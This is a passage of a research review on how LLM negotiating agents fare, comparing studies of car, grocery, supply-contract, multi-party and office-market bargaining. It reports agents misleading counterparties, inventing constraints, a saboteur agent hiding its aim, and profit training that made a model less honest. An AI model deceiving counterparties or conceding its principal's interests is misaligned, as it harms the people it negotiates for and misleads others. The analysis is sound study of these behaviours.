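The most detailed evidence for accommodation is *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, in which Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce had two agents negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to settle ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent had its own random weights for these terms and valued a contract by the weighted sum. The researchers rescaled this value so that an agent scored 0 for a contract at its walk-away point and 1 for its ideal contract.

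With ten terms to negotiate, both sides can gain by trading concessions. A seller that cares about price but not colour should let the buyer choose the colour in return for more money. Such trades are easier when an agent knows what the other side wants, so in some negotiations the researchers gave an agent a list of the other side's priorities, ranked as critical, important or flexible. They told the agent to use these as leverage and never to give anything away for free.

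Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations under each of four conditions:

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the list failed to help the seller than that it did harm. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 gave nearly the same result, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

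The agents did take in the list. Another language model read their written reasoning and recorded what each agent thought the other side wanted. Informed buyers were right roughly 70% of the time by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. In one negotiation, the buyer correctly noted before any offers that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked the annual service plan.

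The sellers gave way on more than price. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers did not recover the loss through a higher price. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average between deals in which the seller gave way on the model or interior and deals in which the buyer did.

The seller scored lower in every condition, but this is weaker evidence because the set-up may explain some of the difference. The seller's price range went up to $55,000, while the buyer could pay no more than $45,000, so the seller could never get its ideal price.

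### Concessions with nothing in return

Cosentino and colleagues also checked whether agents got anything back when they conceded. They compared each offer with the same agent's previous one and calculated two figures:

- Concession to the other side: c = Σ max(0, d × Δ), added up over the terms that the agent's reasoning mentions.
- Gain for itself: g = (1/K) Σ sign(θ) × Δ, averaged over the agent's own K highest priorities.

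Here Δ is the change in a term, measured as a fraction of the agent's permitted range. The direction d is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of the term and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. The sign of θ gives the direction the agent itself prefers.

Suppose a seller's two top priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. It thinks the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts its price from $40,000 to $37,000. The price range is $30,000 wide, so c is 0.1. If the seller changes nothing else, g is (−0.1 + 0)/2, or −0.05. If the same offer also reduces the trade-in allowance from $7,000 to $5,000, a fifth of the allowance's range, g is (−0.1 + 0.2)/2, or +0.05. A seller using its knowledge well would mostly make the second kind of offer.

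When an agent made a concession, g was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. Qwen sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen buyers held back. DeepSeek-R1 buyers and sellers both accommodated.

A low g in one turn doesn't prove bad bargaining, because the other side might respond with a concession in its next offer. The final scores suggest that informed sellers rarely got such concessions.

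As mentioned earlier, the final price followed the first proposed price and depended little on how much the agents cared about price. That finding comes from 123 of these negotiations, all over a sedan. The researchers did not set the opening prices, so a seller that opened high might have been a tougher bargainer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) gives better evidence of cause, because it compared camera negotiations that opened at $550 with ones that opened at $520. With GPT and Gemini models, the higher opening generally led to a higher final price.

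### Making agents name what they want in return

Perhaps the agents gave things away because nothing prompted them to ask for anything back. To test this, Cosentino and colleagues made both agents write a trade plan before every offer. The plan had to name a term to concede, a term to demand and a package in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that".

The plan did not help. When both sides had the priority lists, it raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%. The seller's average score rose from 0.440 to 0.463 and the buyer's fell from 0.725 to 0.696, but these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The deals were also no closer to efficient contracts, which cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. The average distance to the nearest such contract was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. The results for DeepSeek-R1 were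 similar.

In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include the accessories but wanted the allowance back at $5,000. Each offer was a sensible trade by itself, but the seller's demand cancelled what the buyer had just asked for.

This result complicates the accommodation view. The agents could ask for something in return when told to, so politeness alone does not explain their failure to ask. They also seem to have had trouble planning over several turns, which could affect a model with no tendency to please.

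### Selling a scarce good to the first bidder

In *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026), agents play a version of the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. They trade resources, use them to produce more valuable ones, and bid for technologies and colonies. Almost every player needs something another player has, so most trades can benefit both sides, but the terms determine who gains more.

In one game, an agent held a scarce Hypertech token that several other players had said they wanted. It accepted the first offer, which looked fair, without making a counteroffer or asking the other players what they would offer. Feng, Chen and He call this passive and overly polite bargaining and describe it as a recurring pattern, but they don't report how often it happened.

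The example is consistent with accommodation, since the agent could see the demand and did not need a false belief to accept. It is also consistent with the shopping agents' first-proposal bias. The software may have encouraged the behaviour too, because the part of the agent that handled trades judged whether an incoming offer improved its present position, and almost any fair offer for a spare token passes that test. A better test would have been whether the offer beat what the next buyer might pay.

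Other trades in these games came from misjudging what goods were worth. GPT-4o-mini gave three units of industry, worth 3 in total, for one ship worth 1 and considered it a very good deal. Qwen-Plus asked for goods worth 5.5 in return for a single ship, which an agent that always gave way would not have done.

### What correct beliefs rule out

A credulous agent makes reasonable choices given what it believes, so correcting its beliefs should correct its choices. Giving the car sellers accurate information did not improve their results, which is evidence against credulity as the cause of their losses.

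But the list covered only what the buyer wanted, not the worst deal it would accept. A seller could therefore know that the buyer cared about price and still believe a false claim that $35,000 was the buyer's limit. The researchers measured sellers' beliefs about the buyer's preferences but did not check their beliefs about its limit.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to closing that gap. In it, 13 models bargained over a price with a simulated counterparty, which had a private limit, a level of urgency and a bargaining attitude. Because the researchers had written the rules for the counterparty's behaviour, they could calculate the correct probabilities for all three after every message. Each model bargained in three conditions: using its own estimates, given the correct probabilities, and given the counterparty's true characteristics.

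The table shows how much of the gap between the model's earnings and those of a calculated reference strategy each step closed. The last column is the part of the gap that remained after the model knew the truth. A negative figure there means the informed model earned more than the reference strategy.

| Model | Correct probabilities | The truth revealed | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
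| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Correct probabilities closed less than a fifth of the gap for each of these models, so mistaken beliefs about the counterparty, including its limit, were not their main problem. But the simulated counterparties did not forge documents or invent credentials, so this evidence is about bargaining but doesn't cover every kind of deception.

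All 13 models earned less when the counterparty's messages revealed its attitude, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the available surplus, and Zhang and colleagues found that warm messages led agents to concede too much. In this simulation, a conciliatory counterparty conceded faster, so an agent that believed the friendly tone and wanted the best price should have held out for longer. Conceding because the counterparty is friendly is much closer to accommodation than to credulity.

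The agents almost never broke their own price limits, though. When no price could suit both sides, any deal required the agent to break its limit. Twelve of the 13 models never did so, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 0.17% of cases. For current models, accommodation seems mostly to affect how good a deal they get within their limits.

### Can we trust the stated reasoning?

One objection is that an agent's written reasoning may not drive its choices. An informed seller, for example, could repeat the buyer's priorities from its prompt without using them. The language model that extracted the beliefs from this reasoning could also have misread it.

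This objection weakens the explanation more than the result. We can see from the sellers' scores, without reading their reasoning, that they did not gain from having accurate information. But the scores don't show why. A seller might have ignored the list, misunderstood how to use it, or used it as a guide to what would please the buyer. Only the last is clearly accommodation. The Qwen sellers tended to move towards what they said the buyer wanted, which supports that reading, but this evidence relies on the same written reasoning.

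A better experiment would change the information given to the seller and record the seller's offers. If the seller received a list with the false entry that the buyer wanted a blue car, and then offered blue without asking for anything in return, the offer would show how the seller was using the list.

### Fear of losing the deal

Caution could produce the same concessions. As with the modest proposals in the chip-trading games, a seller that judges by the worst case may not ask for more because it can't rule out that the buyer will walk away. It would look accommodating without trying to please anyone.

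The rules of the car negotiation make this less likely early on. The agents could exchange offers for more than 30 turns, so the buyer could refuse a demand without ending the talks. A fearful seller should at least have asked for more in the first few rounds, when asking carried little risk.

But the instructions gave both agents a reason to worry about losing the deal. They included the line "Making a deal is important!" and told the agents that any deal that beat their walk-away point was better than none, and to accept any such offer in the final round. Some agents may therefore have conceded because they were following their own side's instructions. Since the buyer and seller had the same instructions, this doesn't explain why Qwen sellers conceded so much more than Qwen buyers. Repeating the experiment without those lines would show how much they affected the concessions.

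The last two columns of the *TERMS-Bench* table help separate fear from accommodation. An agent that knows the other side's limit has much less reason to fear asking for too much, while an agent that simply tries to please should still settle for less than it could get. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, revealing the limit closed the rest of the gap, so plain accommodation can't account for much of their loss. This does not prove that they were hedging, because any negotiator does better with that information. Claude Opus 4.6 still had 29% of its gap left, so accommodation could explain more of its loss.

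A gap between knowledge and action is not enough to show that an agent is too accommodating, because the agent may be losing money by failing to agree. GPT-4o-mini had nearly all of its gap left, but when a deal was possible, it reached one only 52.2% of the time, while the other models did so at least 95% of the time.

### Models that give way in different roles

If helpfulness training is the main cause, sellers should usually give way to buyers, because a buyer is more like the user an assistant learns to serve. The Qwen and DeepSeek sellers did this in the car experiment, but the pattern does not hold for every model.

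In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50% with Google's Gemini models and 40% with OpenAI's models. With Alibaba's strongest model, the buyer's share was 91.4%. All three companies train their models to be helpful, so a general tendency to please can't explain why OpenAI's buyers did worse than its sellers. The generosity of the Qwen car sellers may be partly specific to Qwen models.

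The nine models did share a tendency not to press an advantage. When each extra round of negotiation reduced the deal's value by 60% for the buyer and only 10% for the seller, theory predicted that the buyer would get about 13% of the surplus, but buyers got 40.2%. When Liang and Xu reversed the advantage, theory predicted about 91% for the buyer, but buyers got only 70.9%. Both sides knew how much delay would reduce the deal's value for each of them, so a false belief about patience can't explain the result. The stronger side may have been accommodating the weaker one, or the models may have been drawn to an even split because it seemed fair.

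## Does lying to an agent pay?

If agents lose money because they are too trusting, those who lie to them should come out ahead. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone et al.) gave one side of a bargain private information that it could use to mislead the other. The informed agents routinely misled their counterparties but usually got the worse deal themselves.

### Haggling over groceries

A buyer and a seller bargain over one of ten cheap goods, such as rice, salt or bread. In each round, both submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. If six rounds pass without a deal, both get nothing.

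For every trade, the researchers drew new reservation prices at random. A rice seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and a rice buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. There were four information conditions:

- Both sides know both limits.
- The seller knows both limits, while the buyer knows only the range for the seller's limit.
- The buyer knows both limits, while the seller knows only the range for the buyer's limit.
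- Each side knows its own limit and the range for the other's.

An informed agent's instructions also described what the other side did not know. An uninformed agent got no warning when the other side knew its limit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played both sides of 320 trades. GPT-5.2, knowing both sides' true limits, read the transcripts and scored the agents from 0 to 4 on honesty and credulity. For honesty, 0 means an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 means misleading claims that are technically true, and 2 means keeping quiet about damaging facts. For credulity, 0 means dismissing everything the other side says, 2 means weighing it critically, and 3 means tending to trust it without pushing back.

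### The side that knew less did better

Informed agents' average honesty scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, which means they usually misled without quite lying. For example, one Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. Uninformed agents' average credulity scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.69, slightly more trusting than neutral.

If agents are too trusting, informed agents should have profited from this. The table shows each side's average share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

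| Model | Uninformed buyer | Informed seller | Uninformed seller | Informed buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.287 | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.694 | 0.281 | 0.636 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.661 | 0.327 | 0.618 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0.666 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.583 | 0.417 | 0.643 | 0.345 |

The uninformed side won in all ten comparisons. Informed agents also did worse than agents in trades where neither side knew the other's limit. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit got between 0.15 and 0.19 less of the surplus, or about 14 to 17 cents on a typical bag of rice, and buyers who knew the seller's limit got between 0.06 and 0.21 less. An informed agent could probably have done better by ignoring what it knew. The car sellers in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* similarly failed to profit from their list of the buyer's priorities.

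Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that, according to bargaining theory, an informed party should instead be able to take most of the surplus, either by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer or by holding out. The prediction is less firm for this game because offers are simultaneous, so neither side can make a final offer that the other must accept or reject. Suppose any price from $1.80 to $2.60 suits both sides and one round remains. If each expects the other to name $2.05, neither can gain by naming anything else, and the same is true of $2.40. Theory therefore allows many splits, but it gives no reason to expect the informed side to do consistently worse.

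### How an opening offer can win

In a rice trade, a buyer could benefit from not knowing the seller's limit. Suppose the seller's limit is $1.80 and the buyer's is $2.60, which leaves a surplus of 80 cents. The seller knows the buyer's limit, so it opens at $2.60 because asking for more would be pointless. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10. It opens at $1.50, which it thinks the seller might accept, but which is 30 cents below the seller's limit.

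If each side then moves 11 cents a round, the offers meet at $2.05 in round six. The buyer gains 55 cents and the seller 25, which are shares of 0.69 and 0.31, close to Sonnet 4.6's averages. The buyer gets the larger share without telling or refuting any lies, entirely because it opened low. A buyer that knew the seller's limit might have thought such a low offer too unrealistic to propose.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces all four conditions. Suppose that informed agents open at the other side's true limit, uninformed agents open 30 cents beyond it, and both sides concede at the same speed:

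| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens | Seller opens | Final price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.80 | $2.60 | $2.20 | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Seller only | $1.50 | $2.60 | $2.05 | 55 cents | 25 cents |
| Buyer only | $1.80 | $2.90 | $2.35 | 25 cents | 55 cents |
| Neither | $1.50 | $2.90 | $2.20 | 40 cents | 40 cents |

The split was also close to even in the experiment when both sides knew both limits. When neither side knew both, three of the models still split the surplus almost evenly, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B sellers got 0.56 and 0.60 of the surplus.

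This explanation holds only if uninformed agents open near the end of the range that favours them, and at least some of them planned to. Before a bread trade in which neither side knew the other's limit, an Opus 4.7 buyer wrote in its private notes that it would open low as an anchor, and the seller wrote that it would open high and concede slowly.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues print five trades between untrained agents, chosen to illustrate lying or unusually high and low scores. In all five, the final price was within 10 cents of the halfway point between the opening offers:

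| Product | What the judge found | Opening bid and ask | Halfway point | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Seller lied (honesty 0) | $1.50, $3.20 | $2.35 | $2.30 |
| Rice | Seller lied (honesty 0) | $2.30, $2.65 | $2.475 | $2.435 |
| Bananas | Seller revealed its true limit (honesty 3) | $1.20, $2.10 | $1.65 | $1.55 |
| Salt | Both sides sceptical (credulity 1) | $0.75, $1.55 | $1.15 | $1.075 |
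| Bottled water | Both sides trusting (credulity 3) | $3.50, $4.75 | $4.125 | $4.10 |

The bread trade is the strongest apparent evidence that lying pays. The seller, whose limit was $1.32, claimed that $1.50 barely covered its flour and time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. They traded at $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. But the seller made the $2.30 claim in the final round, just as the buyer was submitting its matching bid, so that claim can't have caused the bid. Earlier claims may have helped, though the price still ended slightly below the halfway point.

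Five hand-picked trades are weak evidence, and tougher agents may both make more extreme opening offers and concede less. But a controlled comparison in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* points the same way as those trades, since the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

### Did the lies move the price?

Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain their result in two incompatible ways. When they present the scores, they attribute the uneven prices to deceptive informed agents and credulous uninformed ones, and write that the uninformed side made concessions that hurt it. That is backwards, since the uninformed side got more than half. The explanation in their conclusion fits the results much better. There they argue that the lies were not credible enough to determine the price, whereas the uninformed side's anchor contained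 no factual claim to question.

This is puzzling because the judge had rated the uninformed agents as mildly credulous. The reason may be that the rating scale combines how trusting an agent is with how hard it bargains. An agent scores 1 if it is distrustful and ruthlessly pursues its own interest, and 4 if it is trusting and helpful even at its own expense. An agent that answers politely but keeps its offers firm could therefore score as credulous without losing anything. In the bottled-water trade, the uninformed Sonnet 4.6 seller scored 3 for credulity and still took 58% of the surplus.

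Credulity scores don't predict losses across models either. Sonnet 4.6's uninformed buyers were the most credulous, at 2.58, but they took the largest share. All five models also had lower credulity scores when neither side knew the other's limit, even though these agents knew no more about the other side's limit than uninformed agents did in the one-sided conditions. The judge had a different prompt in that condition, so the change may not reflect the agents' behaviour.

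A lie could have been worth a lot if the other side believed it. In the rice trade above, a buyer that learns nothing from the seller's messages keeps its average guess of $1.65 for the seller's limit. If it splits the difference between that guess and its own limit of $2.60, the price is about $2.13. If it believed a false limit of $2.10, the highest possible, the price would be $2.35. The lie would earn the seller about 22 cents more, or 28% of the surplus. The informed sellers' earnings show no gain of that size.

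Lying may still have helped the informed agents, who might have done even worse without it. To measure its effect, the experiment would need a condition in which informed agents had to tell the truth or say nothing.

The result has other limits. All ten goods cost $5 or less. Each model bargained only with itself, so its average earnings across both roles had to be about half the surplus, and the comparison can't show whether a more dishonest model earns more. GPT-5.2 was both the only judge and one of the contestants. A deal was also always possible, since every rice buyer and seller, for example, could accept $2.10. In a real market, a seller who claims it can't go lower is sometimes telling the truth, and the buyer has to decide when to walk away.

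### Taking away the words

Liang and Xu came closer to the missing condition by repeating their supply-contract negotiations with numerical offers and no messages. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was strong or weak, and could gain by passing off strong demand as weak. Buyers with strong demand did this in about 4% of their messages. Subtler misdirection was more common. A language model compared both sides' messages with their private reasoning and found that agents understated their profits in 14.1% of turns and invented constraints in 9.4%.

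Removing all messages hardly changed the average division of the surplus. Buyers got 53.5% with messages and 54.8% without, so neither side depended much on false statements overall.

The average hides large differences between models. Without messages, GPT-4o-mini buyers got 64.1% instead of 39.8%, and GPT-5-mini buyers got 51.3% instead of 41.9%. The messages cost these buyers money, possibly because they believed sellers too readily. But false claims may not be the cause, because the messages also contained honest arguments and polite requests. For Google's two more capable models, removing the messages helped the sellers instead.

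One large comparison suggests that lying gives negotiators a slight advantage. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate with one another in scenarios adapted from business-school courses, and a judge model counted each side's lies. In 3,270 job and licensing deals, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points of the surplus. The gap between the two sides was usually smaller than one lie per message, and a gap of one standard deviation was associated with a gain of 1.9 points.

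The comparison accounts for which models were playing, but it can't show that lying caused the gain, because the researchers did not control how much anyone lied. An agent that pushes harder in a particular negotiation may also bluff more. The side that the judge considered more trustworthy got less, by a similar amount, which would also happen if the judge's scores partly reflected how hard each side bargained. When the models haggled over price alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told about 0.50 lies per message and got 42% of the surplus, while GPT-5 told 0.29 and got 63%. Lying may help a little, but it doesn't make up for weak bargaining.

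### Training a negotiator for profit

An agent trained only to make money should learn to lie if lying works. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won. They trained buyers against an unchanged seller and sellers against an unchanged buyer, using two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The trained side knew the other side's limit.

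In the table, price changes and earnings are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is scored on the scale from 0 to 4. Price changes cover only completed deals, while earnings include failed negotiations as zero.

| Trained agent | Change in price | Change in its honesty | Change in its earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 | +0.34 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 | +0.37 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 | +0.31 |
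| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 | +0.18 |

Training for profit made the agents much better at getting a good price but noticeably less honest, even though deception itself was not rewarded. Miceli-Barone and colleagues see this as a safety problem, which it is whether or not the dishonesty was profitable. The seller whose honesty fell furthest gained the least, because the share of negotiations it closed with a deal fell by 28 percentage points.

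Other results suggest that tougher offers, rather than lies, produced most of the gain. The researchers repeated the buyer training with a different way of scaling the rewards. Under CISPO, honesty fell by 0.18 instead of 0.36, but the price fell by 0.40, nearly as much as the original 0.46. If lying had caused most of the price drop, halving the decline in honesty should have reduced that drop more.

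The researchers also trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. In one trade for 5 kg of salt, the buyer's maximum was $6.17 and the seller's minimum was $4.52. Before training, the buyer opened by bidding its maximum and paid $5.84. After training, the buyer opened at $5.50, the seller asked for $7.00, and they settled at $6.50, above the buyer's maximum. The opening messages before and after training were almost interchangeable remarks about finding a fair deal, yet the judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty. The honesty score may therefore partly reflect the price an agent asks for.

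The salt buyer paid 33 cents more than its own limit. No lie about the seller's costs could justify that, because the buyer could have bought the salt elsewhere for $6.17. The unchanged buyers facing the CISPO-trained seller also paid more than their limits on average, and their share of the surplus fell from 0.63 to slightly below zero. In these cases, a small model was either giving in to the seller or failing to check the price against its limit.

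Trained buyers also became slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. Their score rose by 0.11 on the five-point scale, with a similar rise in about ten separate training runs. In the same trades, the GRPO buyer increased its earnings by 0.14 of the surplus. An agent can evidently become more trusting in conversation, at least as this judge measures it, and still pay less.

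When the same trained model played both buyer and seller, the split was still uneven, with prices mostly moving in the seller's favour. The agents also closed fewer deals, which reduced the total gains from trade in some conditions.

### Recognising a saboteur without stopping it

A liar might profit only until its counterparties learn not to trust it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn which counterparties not to trust over repeated negotiations, and whether that knowledge helps them.

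Five parties, such as a delivery company and a city transport department, negotiate the terms of a project. A complete deal settles five issues with four options each. The parties take turns proposing deals, and a deal passes if at least four of the five, including the proposer, accept it. Each party has a private score for every deal and a fallback score that it receives if nothing passes in 15 rounds. One party wants the talks to fail and has instructions to hide this behind plausible objections.

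The same parties played 20 games together, and the researchers ran each series ten times. Every game had at least seven possible deals that would leave all four honest parties better off than their fallback, and the honest parties could pass any of them without the saboteur.

After each game, every agent updated a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, starting from 0.5. Agents could not see transcripts of earlier games, so these scores were all they carried forward. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting them: a fixed rubric of five behaviours, criteria that the agent chose for itself, and a standard reputation formula. For the formula, the agent counts positive and negative acts, such as keeping a commitment or contradicting an earlier endorsement, and the software calculates

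trust = (P + 1) / (P + N + 2).

Here P and N are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game with any evidence adds one unit, split between P and N in proportion to the counts of positive and negative evidence. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every game. A party with a perfect record scores 0.67 after one game and 0.74 after two.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning on. By the fifth game in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

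With the reputation formula, trust in the saboteur stayed near 0.5 because agents recorded little evidence against it, while trust in the honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. When Gemini chose its own criteria, its trust in the saboteur fell to about 0.2. Grok, choosing its own criteria without advice, raised its trust in the saboteur to 0.62, though it trusted the others more. Agents given the role of hard bargainer often took steady refusal as a sign of reliability.

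Knowing whom to distrust was not enough to ensure agreement. The table shows the share of games that ended in agreement when agents chose their own trust criteria and in two control conditions. Two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers in the main setting, compared with one in the easier setting.

| Condition | Gemini, main | Gemini, easier | Grok, main | Grok, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
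| No trust scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores, no advice | 47.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% | 45.0% |
| Scores and advice on using them | 47.0% | 52.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% |
| Advice, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Advice, random scores | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

Trust scores alone produced no statistically clear improvement for either model. When the agents also received advice, the scores helped Grok considerably but helped Gemini only in the easier setting. The controls show that the advice worked only when paired with real information. In another test, the researchers gave Grok the advice along with the scores it had formed without advice. In the easier setting, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores. The agents therefore already had useful information but had not acted on it.

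Most of the failed games came within one vote of a deal. Two rejections defeat a proposal, and the saboteur usually cast one. The other came from an honest hard bargainer that held out for better terms, even though the proposal was better than its fallback. With trust scores in the main setting, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

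Suppose an agent's fallback is worth 62 points, the deal on the table is worth 77, and it hopes for one worth 92. Let p be the chance that the better deal later passes, with no agreement otherwise. Holding out is worth

92p + 62(1 − p) = 62 + 30p,

which beats 77 only if p is above one half. In the main setting without trust scores, fewer than half of the games ended in any deal at all, so holding out was probably a poor bet.

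The agents' instructions were partly to blame, because they told hard bargainers to reject merely acceptable deals and ignore time pressure. A negotiator without that role might have settled sooner.

Starting with low trust did not solve the problem either. Grok singled out the saboteur 14.1 percentage points more often when its initial trust in everyone was 0.1 instead of 0.9, but the agreement rates, 51.5% and 53.5%, were too close to tell apart.

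### What this means for belief, caution and accommodation

Neither experiment fits well with the view that agents are exploited because they trust too much. Misleading an agent about a price limit brought no obvious gain, and recognising a bad actor did not by itself protect the others. But neither experiment included the kind of lie that worked best in the shops, such as a forged board order or an invented promise. Those lies can change what an agent thinks it is obliged to do, whereas a bluff about costs is a normal part of haggling, and the grocery agents had a stated range to check it against. Agents that believe false orders or promises could still lose money.

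If agents were too cautious, the side facing more uncertainty should give up more to secure a deal. An uninformed rice buyer could offer $2.10, which every possible seller could accept. Over the whole range of limits, trading at that price would give each side half the surplus on average. Uninformed buyers got more than half, so they were not giving up surplus to secure a deal. The informed side gave up more, although it had less to fear unless it worried that an uninformed opponent would never make a realistic offer. The hard bargainers in the voting games were too bold, since an agent that judged by the worst case would have taken the 77 points rather than risk ending with 62.

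Accommodation, a tendency to give way, fits the behavior of the informed hagglers best. The Sonnet 4.6 buyer in the bottled-water trade knew that the seller would go as low as $3.03, but opened at $3.50 and said this would give the seller "a fair return". That offer gave away a quarter of the surplus before the seller had asked for anything. Yet an agent that bargains badly, or aims for a fair price against an opponent that doesn't, would behave the same way. The hard bargainers in the voting games refused deals they should have accepted, so any tendency to give way depends heavily on the role an agent is assigned.

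A further grocery experiment could separate the effect of believing a claim from the effect of anchoring on an opening price. The researchers would script one side's offers and independently vary how extreme its opening price is and whether its message contains a false limit, a true limit or neither. The other agent is responding to the claim if its later offers change with the message, and to the anchor if they change only with the opening price.

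## Do stronger models and training for profit remove the weakness?

In the grocery trades, the informed agent got the worse deal with every model, from the small Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.7. A more capable model therefore would not obviously fix the weakness. Training for profit raised the earnings of the small Qwen3-8B, but the gains came from untrained counterparties. Similarly, a stronger agent could earn more because it makes fewer mistakes or because it profits from the mistakes of others.

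### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees again.

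Four markets ran in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people exchanged the goods as agreed.

Opus did better than Haiku as both buyer and seller. Its users each completed about two more deals. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05.

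Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the effect of the buyer's model, because the two averages cover different goods. The $2.45 estimate is based on comparisons of the same item.

On these estimates, the two advantages nearly cancel, so the price of an item would rise by only 23 cents if both sides switched from Haiku to Opus. A better agent therefore gets its owner a better price mainly when the other side has a worse agent.

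Some owners had asked their agents to bargain hard. Goods from these sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices that the owners had set. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers with aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more than other buyers, also well within chance. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one haggled throughout as an exasperated cowboy at its owner's request, but telling an agent to be tough evidently did not give it the skill to get a better price.

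The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results while 11 preferred their Haiku results. This last comparison is too small to settle much, because even if 70% of people preferred their Opus results, a test on 28 people would detect it only about half the time.

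### What the price gap leaves unexplained

Participants got their models at random, so the model must have caused at least some of the difference in results. It is harder to tell what Haiku did wrong, because a seller would get a lower price by being too trusting, too cautious or too accommodating, or by misjudging what an item was worth.

Sales of two items suggest that Opus's advantage came partly from opening prices. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent selling the same ruby asked $40, and the buyer negotiated it down to $35. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku selling. In the $65 sale, the seller suggested about $75, the buyer offered $55, and they met halfway. Even though it also ran on Opus, the buyer's agent had announced at the start that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike.

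Haiku's low opening price for the ruby could come from a low estimate of its value, a prediction that a higher price would drive buyers away, or a tendency to make offers that seem reasonable. An experimenter could test whether opening prices explain why Haiku sells for less by giving Haiku sellers the opening prices that Opus chose for the same goods. If Haiku still sold for less, the problem would be how it responds to offers.

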